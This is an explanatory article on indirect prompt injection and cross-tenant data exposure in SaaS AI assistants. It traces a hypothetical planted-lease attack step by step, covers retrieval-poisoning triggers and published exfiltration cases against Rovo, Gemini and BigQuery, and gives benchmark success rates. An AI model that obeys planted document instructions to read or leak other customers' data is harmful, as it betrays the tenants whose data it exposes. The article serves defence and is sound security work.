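# Indirect prompt injection and cross-tenant data access in SaaS assistants

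## How a SaaS assistant works and where its tenants are separated

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that one company runs centrally and rents to other organisations over the internet. Each customer organisation is a *tenant*, and one running system usually serves them all. Many of these services now include an AI assistant, which is a language model with ordinary software around it that searches a customer's documents, answers questions about them and changes records. The model receives both its instructions and its source documents as text, so a sentence inside a document can work as a command. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. If the assistant's software can reach more than one tenant's data, a command in one document may cause the assistant to move one customer's information into another customer's workspace.

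Whether an indirect prompt injection can expose another tenant's data depends mostly on the software around the model, above all on which component specifies the tenant and which component checks it.

### Separate stores and shared stores

AWS's *SaaS Lens* (2022), a design guide from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, explains tenants with an accounting service: every company that signs up to manage its business there is a tenant. A provider can keep such companies apart by giving each one its own store, for instance its own database, which AWS calls the silo model. Or it can put everybody's data into one store and label every row with the tenant it belongs to, which is the pool model. Plenty of systems do some of each. (AWS calls the mixture a "bridge", though an older paper, AWS's *SaaS partitioning models*, uses that word for one database with separate tables for each tenant.)

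Providers have a financial reason to share systems between tenants. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* advises against separate stores for a service with many small tenants, because of the overhead and because the provider may reach the platform's limits. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, make the same point about the AI parts. If a provider copies the whole assistant for each customer, its costs grow with the number of customers rather than with usage, because N tenants and M models need N × M deployments, while a shared system needs M.

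A provider that puts tenants in a shared store gives up the physical barrier between them. According to Microsoft, when stores are separate, the database instance itself distinguishes one tenant from another. In a shared store, every query has to include a condition on the tenant label, and a query that omits the condition or uses the wrong value can return another tenant's rows. Separate stores do not entirely remove the problem, because code still has to select the store to open and can select the wrong one. AWS describes any breach of the boundary between tenants as a "significant and potentially unrecoverable event" for a SaaS business.

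### One request from login to answer

A hypothetical contract-management service has two customers, Alder and Birch. It stores both customers' contracts in one table and one search index, with a *workspace identifier* on every row and every indexed passage. The identifier names a tenant, but sending it doesn't prove who the sender is or what they may access. An Alder employee logs in, asks the assistant when the warehouse lease ends, and tells it to put the date in the lease's record.

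When an employee logs in, the identity provider, the component that authenticates users, checks their password. It then looks up the account's tenant in the service's own directory, so the employee never types the tenant's name.

The identity provider next issues a *session token*, which accompanies the employee's later requests. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* describes the usual form, a JSON Web Token, which is a signed piece of text containing named values called claims. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* gives a worked example of an assistant for clinics and hospitals. The claims in its token include the user's identifier, the issuer, an expiry time (one hour after issue by default) and a clinic identifier such as "hospital-a", which names the tenant. If a user edits that claim, the signature is no longer valid.

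The web application passes the question and the token to the *orchestration layer*, the software that runs the model, gives it retrieved text and turns its output into calls to other services. In the hospital example, the platform validates the token before any of the assistant's code runs. The orchestration layer can then copy the tenant's name from the validated token. Arceo and Narsing state that their design assumes each token maps to the correct tenant. If the directory assigns an employee to the wrong company, every later check will still pass.

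To find documents, the orchestration layer then sends the search engine a query and a filter. In the hospital example, the filter requires the clinic identifier on a document to equal the one from the token. The search engine applies the filter but cannot check whether the identifier it was given is the right one. The labels on the documents matter just as much. The service attached them at upload, and Arceo and Narsing assume that nobody can alter them afterwards.

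The assistant sends the retrieved passages to the model along with the question. The model performs no tenant checks. Arceo and Narsing treat the model as an untrusted component that may leak any text it receives, so they want the filtering finished before the prompt is built.

To record the date, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The application runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. In many assistants the search is also a tool call, so the model writes the query too. Services increasingly connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues,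 2025) describes the same arrangement there, with the host application between the model and every data source. The gap between a request and its execution is a *validation point*, where ordinary code outside the model can check the request and refuse it.

The developer decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the model or the application's code supplies the tenant identifier in a tool call. If the tool's definition lists a workspace identifier among its arguments, the model generates the value as it does any other text. The security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration of this design, a medical assistant whose record-lookup tool takes a patient number from the model. Alternatively, code can fill in the value from the session. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends this for any argument the application already has, such as an order number. It gives this advice to reduce the model's work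 and does not mention security. The hospital example sends the clinic identifier in headers beside the tool call, outside the part that the model writes.

The *backend*, the service that holds the data, receives the call and carries out the write, so it is the last place to stop a mistake. Microsoft recommends that all code reach the data stores through an API layer that selects only rows from the user's tenant. AWS adds a restriction inside the database. The function behind the tool exchanges the tenant headers for temporary credentials that give access only to that clinic's records. AWS calls those headers trusted because only authenticated requests get past the gateway. But authentication alone does not show that the header identifies the right clinic, so the design also relies on the assistant's code copying the value correctly from the token.

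Finally, the orchestration layer returns the result of the write to the model, which produces the answer, and the web application displays it in the session where the request was made. This step doesn't specify a tenant because the session already determines who receives the answer. If a passage from Birch had entered the prompt earlier, this step would not remove it.

### How documents reach the model

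The search step uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Language models cannot easily revise or extend what they learned in training, so the paper's system looks up information in an external index that its operators can replace.

They split every article of a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million passages. One neural network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The probability of retrieving a passage grows with the inner product of the two vectors:

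$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

The system generates an answer from the few highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training). The score depends only on the question and the passage, neither of which identifies who is asking. This hardly matters when the passages come from Wikipedia, which anyone can read.

Commercial services follow the same steps with different settings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* documents a default of 800-token chunks, where a token here is a word or a fragment of one. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so most of a document is indexed twice. A search returns up to ten results by default, and developers can raise that limit, set a minimum score or add ordinary keyword matching. Matching by meaning finds passages that a keyword search would miss. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI's example gives a sentence about the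 first lunar landing in July 1969 a similarity of 65%, though the two share no words, while a sentence about eating a moon cake gets 28%. Developers can also attach attributes to each file, such as a tenant label, and filter on them before the results are ranked. An optional setting rewrites the user's query automatically, so the search may use different words from those the user typed.

The last step, which combines the question with a retrieved passage, is the one that matters for security. Lewis and colleagues "simply concatenate" the two. Today's assistants add more structure but still produce one sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens that holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. OpenAI even inserts the list of available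 tools as text into the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the developer.

Markers divide the stream into roles, and each role is supposed to have a rank. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output, including a retrieved document, as information rather than instructions. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and the model has only learned in training to treat the roles differently. No separate mechanism enforces the ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside the model, only a prediction of the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that delimiters, role labels and written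 warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the text contained a command to do something else. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Willison later credited a user with the handle @himbodhisattva, who had already posted the phrase on 13 May 2022.

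In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for instructions placed in content that an assistant later reads while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the assistant, only a way to get text into something it is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to a human reader worked against Bing Chat. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's screening software approves it.

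David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing instructions and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C's article argues that there may never be a complete fix. If that is right, a service cannot rely on the model to keep tenants apart, and the separation has to hold even when the model follows the wrong instructions.

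### The background assistant

Alder and Birch's contract service also runs an assistant that users don't talk to. Whenever someone uploads a document, a background job has the assistant write a summary and prepare updates to the contract's record, such as a new end date. Because no user is present, the job has no session token to copy a tenant from. It runs instead under a *service account*, a credential that belongs to a program. The developers gave this account access to every workspace because the same job serves every customer. The assistant therefore calls tools with its own credentials and not with a user's permissions, which Arceo and Narsing describe as a general weakness of assistants in shared systems.

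When an Alder employee uploads a file, the web application takes the workspace identifier, which names the tenant, from the employee's session and stores it with the job. The orchestration layer then writes that identifier into the prompt. The assistant's tools for searching documents, reading records and drafting changes each take a workspace identifier as an argument, which the model fills in. The backend checks that the service account's credential is valid, and this check always passes. It does not compare the workspace in the call with the workspace of the upload.

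This usually works. Alder uploads a lease, the model copies Alder's identifier from the prompt into each call, and the summary arrives in Alder's workspace. But the landlord wrote the lease and can put anything in it, including a sentence addressed to the assistant.

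## The attack chain from document to cross-tenant write

Suppose the landlord's lease does contain instructions for the assistant about Birch. An Alder employee uploads the file without noticing them. A few minutes later the background assistant writes its usual summary in Alder's workspace, and one paragraph gives the rent Birch pays for its own warehouse. Nobody at Birch opened a file or clicked a link, and nobody at Alder asked about Birch.

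### The trace, field by field

The employee uploads the document in the ordinary way, and the document and the background job both correctly get the workspace identifier "alder" from the employee's session. That identifier records which customer uploaded the file, but the service has no field for who wrote it.

The job starts under the service account, and the landlord's words enter the prompt along with the developer's instructions and the identifier "alder".

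For the attack to work, the landlord's passage has to get the model to treat a search for other customers' rents as part of the summary, write "birch" where it would have written "alder", and include what it finds in the summary. The passage doesn't have to defeat any access control, because the model has none. It does have to include Birch's identifier, which in this example is just the customer's name. A long random identifier would be harder to guess, but people paste such values into links and support tickets, so keeping them secret isn't a reliable way to control access.

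The model now writes a tool call to search for warehouse rents, with "birch" as the workspace. This is *steered retrieval*, a search in which injected text has changed the query, source, filter or workspace identifier. The orchestration layer forwards the call and attaches the service account's credential.

The backend accepts the credential as usual, and the account is allowed to read Birch's workspace because it also summarises Birch's uploads. Nothing in the call shows that this job belongs to Alder, so the backend runs the search with the filter "birch", and the search engine correctly returns Birch's passages. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its own authority for a party that lacks it. Here, the assistant follows the landlord's instructions and reads Birch's contracts, which it has the right to read but the landlord does not. Birch's access log records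 this as an ordinary read by the provider's account.

The model writes the summary, including Birch's rent, and calls the drafting tool with "alder" as the workspace and the lease's record as the target. This creates a *draft write*, a change the assistant has prepared but not yet committed. When the job commits it, the service performs a *cross-tenant write*, because it writes one tenant's content to another tenant's workspace.

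Most of the values along the way are the same as for a harmless lease:

| Step | Field | Harmless lease | Landlord's lease | Component that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Workspace of document and job | alder | alder | Web application, from the employee's session |
| Job start | Credential | Service account | Service account | Orchestration layer |
| Search call | Query | Amendments to this lease | Warehouse rents | Model |
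| Search call | Workspace | alder | birch | Model |
| Access decision | Result | Allowed | Allowed | Backend, from the account's permissions |
| Search results | Label on the passages | alder | birch | Web application, when each file was uploaded |
| Draft | Destination workspace | alder | alder | Model |
| Draft | Origin of the content | alder | alder and birch | None: no field exists |
| Commit | Destination workspace | alder | alder | Orchestration layer, from the draft |

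A developer might try to protect the write in the last row by comparing its destination with the job's workspace. Both are "alder", so the check passes. The wrong value was in the search, and by the time of the write only the content it returned remains.

Birch has suffered a breach as soon as anyone at Alder can read its rent, even if the landlord never does. To benefit, the landlord would need a way to see the summary in Alder's workspace, perhaps as a guest whom Alder has invited to check the dates. An Alder employee who both writes and uploads the document can already see the summary.

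A landlord who is also a customer of the service can instead write a passage that leaves the search as it is and changes the workspace in the drafting call, so that Alder's lease terms end up in the landlord's own workspace. Comparing the destination with the job's workspace would catch this version. A service therefore has to check both reads and writes.

### The conditions and the checks that break them

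The landlord's plan works only if every condition in this table holds. All but one of the conditions have a validation point.

| Condition | Validation point | Check that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives an outsider's text in a job whose tools reach other workspaces | Ingestion | Code marks the file as external and withholds those tools |
| The model follows the outsider's text | None | None |
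| The orchestration layer forwards whatever workspace the model wrote | Tool call | Code compares the value with the job's workspace, or overwrites it |
| The backend considers only what the service account may read | Backend | The job runs on a credential that covers Alder alone |
| Retrieved passages enter the prompt whatever their label | Search | Code discards every passage whose label differs from the job's workspace |
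| The drafting tool accepts text of unknown origin | Draft | Code keeps a list of what the model has read and refuses a draft with a foreign source |
| The job commits the draft as it stands | Commit | Code repeats the comparison on the final version before it writes |

Any one of these checks would stop the attack in the example, but some are much more dependable than others.

Attacks are hard to detect at ingestion. Code can strip out hidden text, but the landlord could also write the attack in visible, ordinary English. Contracts consist largely of instructions, so a filter that searches for commands would find them on every page. Code can more reliably act on where a file came from, and withhold the search tool when an outsider wrote the document. But outsiders write most of the contracts a business receives, so this rule would disable much of what the customer pays for.

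There is no row of checks for the model's own behaviour because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, found that attacks still succeed against frontier models from every provider.

The tool call is the easiest place to break the chain. The orchestration layer already holds the job's workspace and can check that every call uses the same one. This strict check causes no false alarms, because a job that summarises Alder's lease has no legitimate reason to search anywhere else. It has to cover every tool, because if the developers fix only the search, the landlord can try the record lookup. When a call fails the check, ending the job and alerting an engineer is safer than returning an error message, since the model may still be following the landlord's text and can try again with another tool.

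A check at the backend protects against more than a check in the calling program, because it applies to every program that calls the backend, including one whose developers forgot to check the workspace. But the backend needs something to compare the request with, and a credential that covers all workspaces doesn't show which one the request should be limited to.

The check on search results is the last one that can keep Birch's data away from the model, and it works only if the labels are right. Once the model has the data, code can no longer follow it reliably. The model may paraphrase a clause, convert a monthly rent into an annual one, or leave out Birch's name, so a program that scans the draft for Birch's exact words may find nothing. A check on the draft therefore has to rely on the list of passages that the model received. This check is crude because a single passage from Birch blocks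 the whole draft, even if the model didn't use it, but that is the right result for a job that should never see Birch's data.

Someone at Alder may see Birch's rent before the write is committed. If the service stores drafts in Alder's workspace for someone there to approve, whoever opens the draft sees the rent. The approval step can keep a wrong figure out of Alder's record, but it does not protect Birch, and the reviewer may not know whose rent it is.

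### Four places for the attacker

In the trace, the attacker can reach the assistant only through a document, and the assistant can read every workspace. The injection may matter more, or not at all, in other arrangements.

To attack through the shared background agent, both the landlord and a dishonest Alder employee would need the injection, because a document is the only way to give this assistant instructions. But the injection only exploits access that the service account had before the lease arrived. If the agent had a credential for Alder alone, the same lease could spoil Alder's summary but could not bring in Birch's rent.

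Suppose the provider connects a chat window to the same tools and service account. The Alder employee can then ask for Birch's rents directly, without planting a document. The security company Noma Labs has described a similar problem in automated workflows, which it calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. Ahmed (2026) reported in *AI Workflow Flaw Could Let Attackers Access Sensitive Data by Simply Asking* that attackers can abuse a workflow's privileged access to internal data without any prompt injection. Neither a filter for hidden instructions nor a model that perfectly separates its user's commands from the text of documents would prevent this, because the attacker is the user. The provider has an ordinary authorisation flaw that the assistant makes easy to exploit.

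The attacker can also work through a victim's employee. Someone at Alder sends Birch a contract containing an injection, and a Birch employee asks the chat assistant about it. This time the assistant uses that employee's session, which is rightly allowed to read Birch's contracts, so the read checks pass. The injection matters here because it lets an outsider direct a session that has Birch's authority.

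To get the data out, the attacker then needs a place where the employee's session can write and the attacker can read. A backend that limits the session to Birch will block a write to Alder's workspace, but the two companies may share a record or comment thread.

Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, described a demonstration by the security company Cato of an attack on Atlassian's connector for AI assistants through a support ticket. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, an employee has an assistant process it, and the assistant can put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. Researchers at Miggo Security similarly placed instructions in the description of a calendar invitation and used them against Google's Gemini assistant, which reads the calendar to answer questions about the user's day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection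 in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the flaw could bypass calendar privacy controls and expose meeting data. Google has since mitigated it.

The hardest case is a user with access to both tenants. Suppose an accountant works for Alder and Birch and has one login for both workspaces. The accountant asks the assistant to summarise the landlord's lease, which contains an injection telling it to search Birch's workspace and write the result in Alder's. The accountant is allowed to do both, so every permission check passes, even with a careful backend and no service account. The problem is that the landlord, not the accountant, chose to combine the two. A model that resisted the injection would prevent this leak entirely, though it would not stop the employee who simply asks for the data. The provider can also restrict each task to one workspace. If the accountant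 is the attacker, the injection is again unnecessary, since anyone who can open both workspaces can copy the figure by hand.

### Similar incidents with a different missing check

Published attacks on AI assistants more often send data to an outside server. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions for this kind of theft: the assistant can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The background job in the contract service meets the first two. Alder and Birch both use this service, so writing Birch's data to a record in Alder's workspace is enough to move it outside Birch. A developer who applies Willison's test might miss this and conclude that the job is safe because it cannot send an email or open a web page.

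The attacks on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, illustrate the difference. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, injected text makes Rovo send out a customer's tickets and documents through its tool for retrieving web addresses, without anyone's approval. The Hacker News (2026) covered a one-click attack on Rovo that extracted a private API key from Confluence, Atlassian's document store, and earned its finder $6,000. It reported that Rovo's permissions still applied, so the attacker could reach only what the signed-in victim could, not the whole tenant. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack demonstrated in September 2025, an email made ChatGPT's research agent send the contents of a Gmail inbox to the attacker's server (eSecurity Planet, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, 2026). Providers can limit such attacks by restricting outgoing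 connections, but this would not hinder the attack in the landlord's lease, which doesn't need an outgoing connection.

Leaks between users of the same tenant need another check. Researchers at the security company Zafran found flaws in Dify, a platform for building AI applications, that allowed leaks both between tenants and within one. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an attacker could preview documents that other tenants had uploaded, and could also obtain a colleague's file by attaching its identifier. Comparing tenants stops only the first attack. Two colleagues at Alder both have the workspace "alder", so the service also has to check which files each of them may open.

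Sometimes the barrier between sessions or between code sandboxes fails. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Security* reports that agent previews on the enterprise platform Writer AI could leak session tokens across tenants and let an outsider take over a victim's account. This flaw, called WriteOut, was disclosed in July 2026 and has been patched. eSecurity Planet reported in September 2026 that supposedly isolated code environments in ChatGPT could exchange data through a shared internal service, which gave one account a hidden channel to another until OpenAI shut the service down. Including the correct workspace identifier in every tool call would not have prevented either flaw.

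Reports do not always use these terms carefully. Uzonyi's *URGENT* (2026), which reported a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI accepted and fixed, has prompt injection in its title but describes a failure to isolate one user's context from another's. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) repeats a claim from a Reddit post that Rovo sessions were reachable across tenants. That claim also concerns broken isolation, and the evidence for it is weak.

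### The closest public case

A search of public reports up to early December 2026 found no case of the full attack chain, in which a planted document leads to a write in another tenant because the backend trusts the wrong workspace identifier. The search was not exhaustive, and a provider that discovers such a case internally may never publish it, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the attack is rare.

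Several cases contain one or two of the links. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched a connector for AI models on 1 May 2025. According to BeyondMachines, Asana discovered on 4 June that a logic flaw had exposed data across customer organisations. Tenant separation failed in an AI feature, but no injected document was involved. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, by a researcher who writes as ferreiraklet, describes an attack that combined two links. A quirk in how a company's chatbot displayed its answers and a missing permission check on a separate service together let an attacker take over accounts in other tenants. A user only had to ask the chatbot a normal question. The attack stole session tokens, but it did not make the assistant search another tenant's documents.

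The nearest match is Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026). BigQuery is Google's data warehouse, and its users can share a canvas, a working page with a Gemini assistant attached. Tenable's researchers gave such an assistant hidden instructions to query a particular table in the victim's project, then shared the canvas with the victim, who belonged to a different tenant. The victim saw only a harmless-looking assistant and the attacker's data source. When the victim sent any message, even a greeting, the assistant ran the query and brought the victim's private data into the canvas.

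Leaving without saving did not protect victims who became suspicious. If the attacker tried to save the canvas from another session, the server stored the data even though the interface reported a failure, and the attacker could read it after refreshing the page.

This case has the injection, the steered retrieval and a write that another tenant can read. Unlike in the landlord's lease case, the instructions were in the assistant's configuration rather than a document, and the query ran with the victim's own permissions. BigQuery therefore accepted no identifier that it should have refused, and a narrower service account would have changed nothing. As in the Birch employee's session, the read is legitimate and the service has to stop the data on its way out. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2025. Google's remedy, in March 2026, was a warning in the interface, which leaves the user to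 notice the danger.

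## How a retrieved document takes over a request

The landlord's lease reached the model automatically because the background job puts every uploaded document into a prompt. A chat assistant is harder to reach because it reads only the few passages that its search returns. A planted document has to outrank the customer's genuine ones before the model can act on it. The attack can fail because the search doesn't return the document or because the model doesn't act on it. Many tests of prompt injection skip the search by pasting the malicious text straight into the prompt.

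### Getting into the search results

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the search step on its own. They chose 100 ordinary questions for each of 11 public document collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million items. For each question, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. A document that contained only the attacker's instructions never did. A command to an assistant has little to do with tax or nutrition, so a search engine that ranks by meaning places it below documents on those subjects.

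To raise the score, the attacker can put a short string of words, called a trigger, in front of the instructions. Let q be the question, a the attacker's instructions and x the trigger. An embedding model E turns each text into a vector, and the search engine compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker looks for the trigger that maximises

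$$f(x) = \cos\big(E(q),\; E(x \,\Vert\, a)\big)$$

where x ‖ a is the trigger followed by the instructions. The document reaches the top five if f(x) is higher than the score of the fifth-best genuine document.

Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot read the collection and so doesn't know the score to beat. But the attacker can send text to the embedding model and get vectors back, as any paying customer of a commercial model can. Their program generates random triggers, scores them, and makes the words in the best ones more likely to appear in the next round. Thirty rounds of 5,000 candidates cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's embedding models, and $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried.

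With triggers of five to ten tokens, the search returned the malicious document for nearly every question in seven of the collections. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and the attack usually worked on them more than 80% of the time. Copying the question into the document, a simpler method from earlier research, worked only about 20% of the time on one of those two. The size of a collection made no visible difference. The attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.82 on questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

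The researchers also tried three defences at the search stage. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success by less than 10% on most collections, and preparing the trigger for several wordings reversed that reduction completely. A filter for unnatural text could detect the malicious documents until the attacker repeated the text inside them, which made it more predictable than ordinary writing. Masking random tokens had almost no effect.

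A real attacker may still fail, because they need a good guess at both the question and the embedding model. Triggers built on a small Qwen model worked 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while triggers built on OpenAI's model worked an average of 74% of the time across the eight models in the study. Chang and colleagues tested only search by meaning. A service that adds keyword matching, or uses a second model to re-sort the results, might be harder to attack.

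The researchers tested the whole attack on the published emails of the energy company Enron. They wrote ten questions that an Enron employee might ask and planted one malicious email for each. In a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, the search found the planted email every time, and in 80% of runs the agents executed a script that stole the user's login keys. A single agent on the same model ran the script in 2% to 4% of cases. The researchers suspect that the agent that ran the code accepted it because it came from another agent, and that it never saw the email itself. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to current models, but the search results don't depend on which model reads them.

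An attacker doesn't need a trigger if they write a document that the customer needs. If an Alder employee asks the chat assistant when the warehouse lease ends, a good search engine will return the clause with the end date. Search engines index documents in passages, so the landlord only has to put the instructions close enough to that clause to be in the same passage. The retrieval barrier therefore protects Alder mostly from strangers and does little against the companies that write its contracts.

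### Four values that injected text can change

In a chat, the model usually writes its first query before it has read any document. The injection arrives with the results and affects the searches that follow. It can change four values in the next tool call:

| Value | Ordinary search for Alder | Steered search | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | End date of the warehouse lease | Rents in all contracts | Alder documents that nobody asked about |
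| Source | Contract index | Connected mailbox | Alder data outside the contract service |
| Filter | This lease, current version | No restriction | Alder's drafts and expired contracts |
| Workspace identifier | alder | birch | Another tenant's documents |

The security company Reco produced a steered query when it tested a Salesforce sales agent running on Anthropic's Fable model. Reco planted a fake internal note in a sales lead. The user asked for help with a follow-up message, but the agent first searched for a different company's deals, as the note instructed. The agent's system prompt had told it to treat the contents of records as data and to report any instructions it found there. The lead's company and the one the agent searched for both appear to have been prospects of the same Salesforce customer, which would mean the search stayed inside one tenant.

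Developers can't simply stop the model from choosing the query, source and filter, because a user who asks for "anything about the roof" needs it to search for "water damage" and "maintenance obligations" too, and perhaps to look in the mailbox. But the model's judgement adds nothing to the choice of workspace identifier, since Alder's employee is working for Alder throughout.

In many search tools, however, the tenant label is just another filter attribute, like the date or document type. If developers let the model write the whole filter, injected text can make it leave out the tenant condition without changing any argument called "workspace". Code should therefore add that condition after the model has written the rest. Even with the tenant fixed, a search steered by injected text can return files inside Alder that the user has no right to open, so some services also filter results by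 each user's permissions.

### Two attacks on Atlassian's Rovo

Two security companies each published one of the attacks on Atlassian's Rovo mentioned earlier, two days apart in August 2026. The malicious text reached the model by a different route in each attack.

In a demonstration, PromptArmor hid malicious instructions in an uploaded file. A user finds a guide to managing a backlog, uploads it, and asks Rovo to organise some tickets in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. Rovo searches Jira and the company's documents, much as the user would expect. It then adds what it found to a web address the attacker chose and opens that address, so the data appears in the attacker's server log. A user who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates. Switching off web search for the whole organisation doesn't stop the attack, because Rovo can still use the tool that opens web addresses.

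PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. According to The Hacker News, PromptArmor received a case number two days later, followed up on 4 June and 29 July, and published on 5 August while the flaw was still open. Atlassian had thanked PromptArmor for the report but sent nothing further.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), published on 7 August, describes an attack through a link. The link could open Rovo's chat page with the user's message already filled in, and Rovo acted on that message as soon as a logged-in user clicked, without asking for confirmation. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that nothing marked the session as having started from an outside link. The data left through Rovo's own research agent, which can browse websites in several steps without further input from the user.

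The link normally contains the identifier of the victim's organisation, but Varonis found that an attacker could leave it blank and Atlassian's site would substitute the user's default organisation. This is the right behaviour for keeping tenants apart, since the value comes from the victim's session and the link cannot send them into another organisation. It also meant that the attacker did not need to find out the identifier.

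Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on 8 July, and the researcher who reported it confirmed the fix. The Hacker News could not establish whether this change also affected the document route, and its article quotes no statement from Atlassian. Customers have no patch to install for either flaw, but they can disconnect services Rovo doesn't need and block Rovo for particular applications.

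Both attacks reached only data that the victim could already see, so a tenant check would have allowed both. The link attack also avoids some defences against malicious documents, such as training the model to treat search results as untrusted, because its text enters the prompt as the user's own message.

### How often injection succeeds

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. One large public measurement comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant wrote text for one spot in a conversation, such as the body of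 an email, and the model then continued its task. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was 4.8% for agents that call tools, the nearest equivalent to the contract assistant, and 2.5% for coding agents.

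These figures are too high for a landlord in one respect, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, whereas the landlord would have to guess. But they are too low in another, because they count only attacks that the assistant concealed. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases and often disclosed it in their answers. If the assistant puts Birch's rent into Alder's summary, Birch's data has leaked even if the assistant says so.

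Those models date from 2025, and newer ones resist the same kind of attack much better. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which developers now use to test new models. TechFeed gives Anthropic's results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. In September, Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on this benchmark.

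OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a 15-attempt rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a different selection of 1,810 attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank its models against Anthropic's. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach at a real company.

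A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely with the software around it. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. For a browser agent on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported rates of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A provider that builds its own assistant on such a model may not get the developer's safeguards, so it shouldn't assume that the lower rate applies.

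Anthropic's strongest result is for browser agents on Opus 5, against which attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that its benchmark of long business tasks includes successful attacks even on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark has achieved this. The company has an interest in finding such attacks, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

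### Training, marking and classifiers

Developers attack their own models to train them to resist injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and rewarded it for finding injections that work. The model under attack learns to finish the user's task and ignore the planted instructions. OpenAI reports that, in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI credits this training for much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement.

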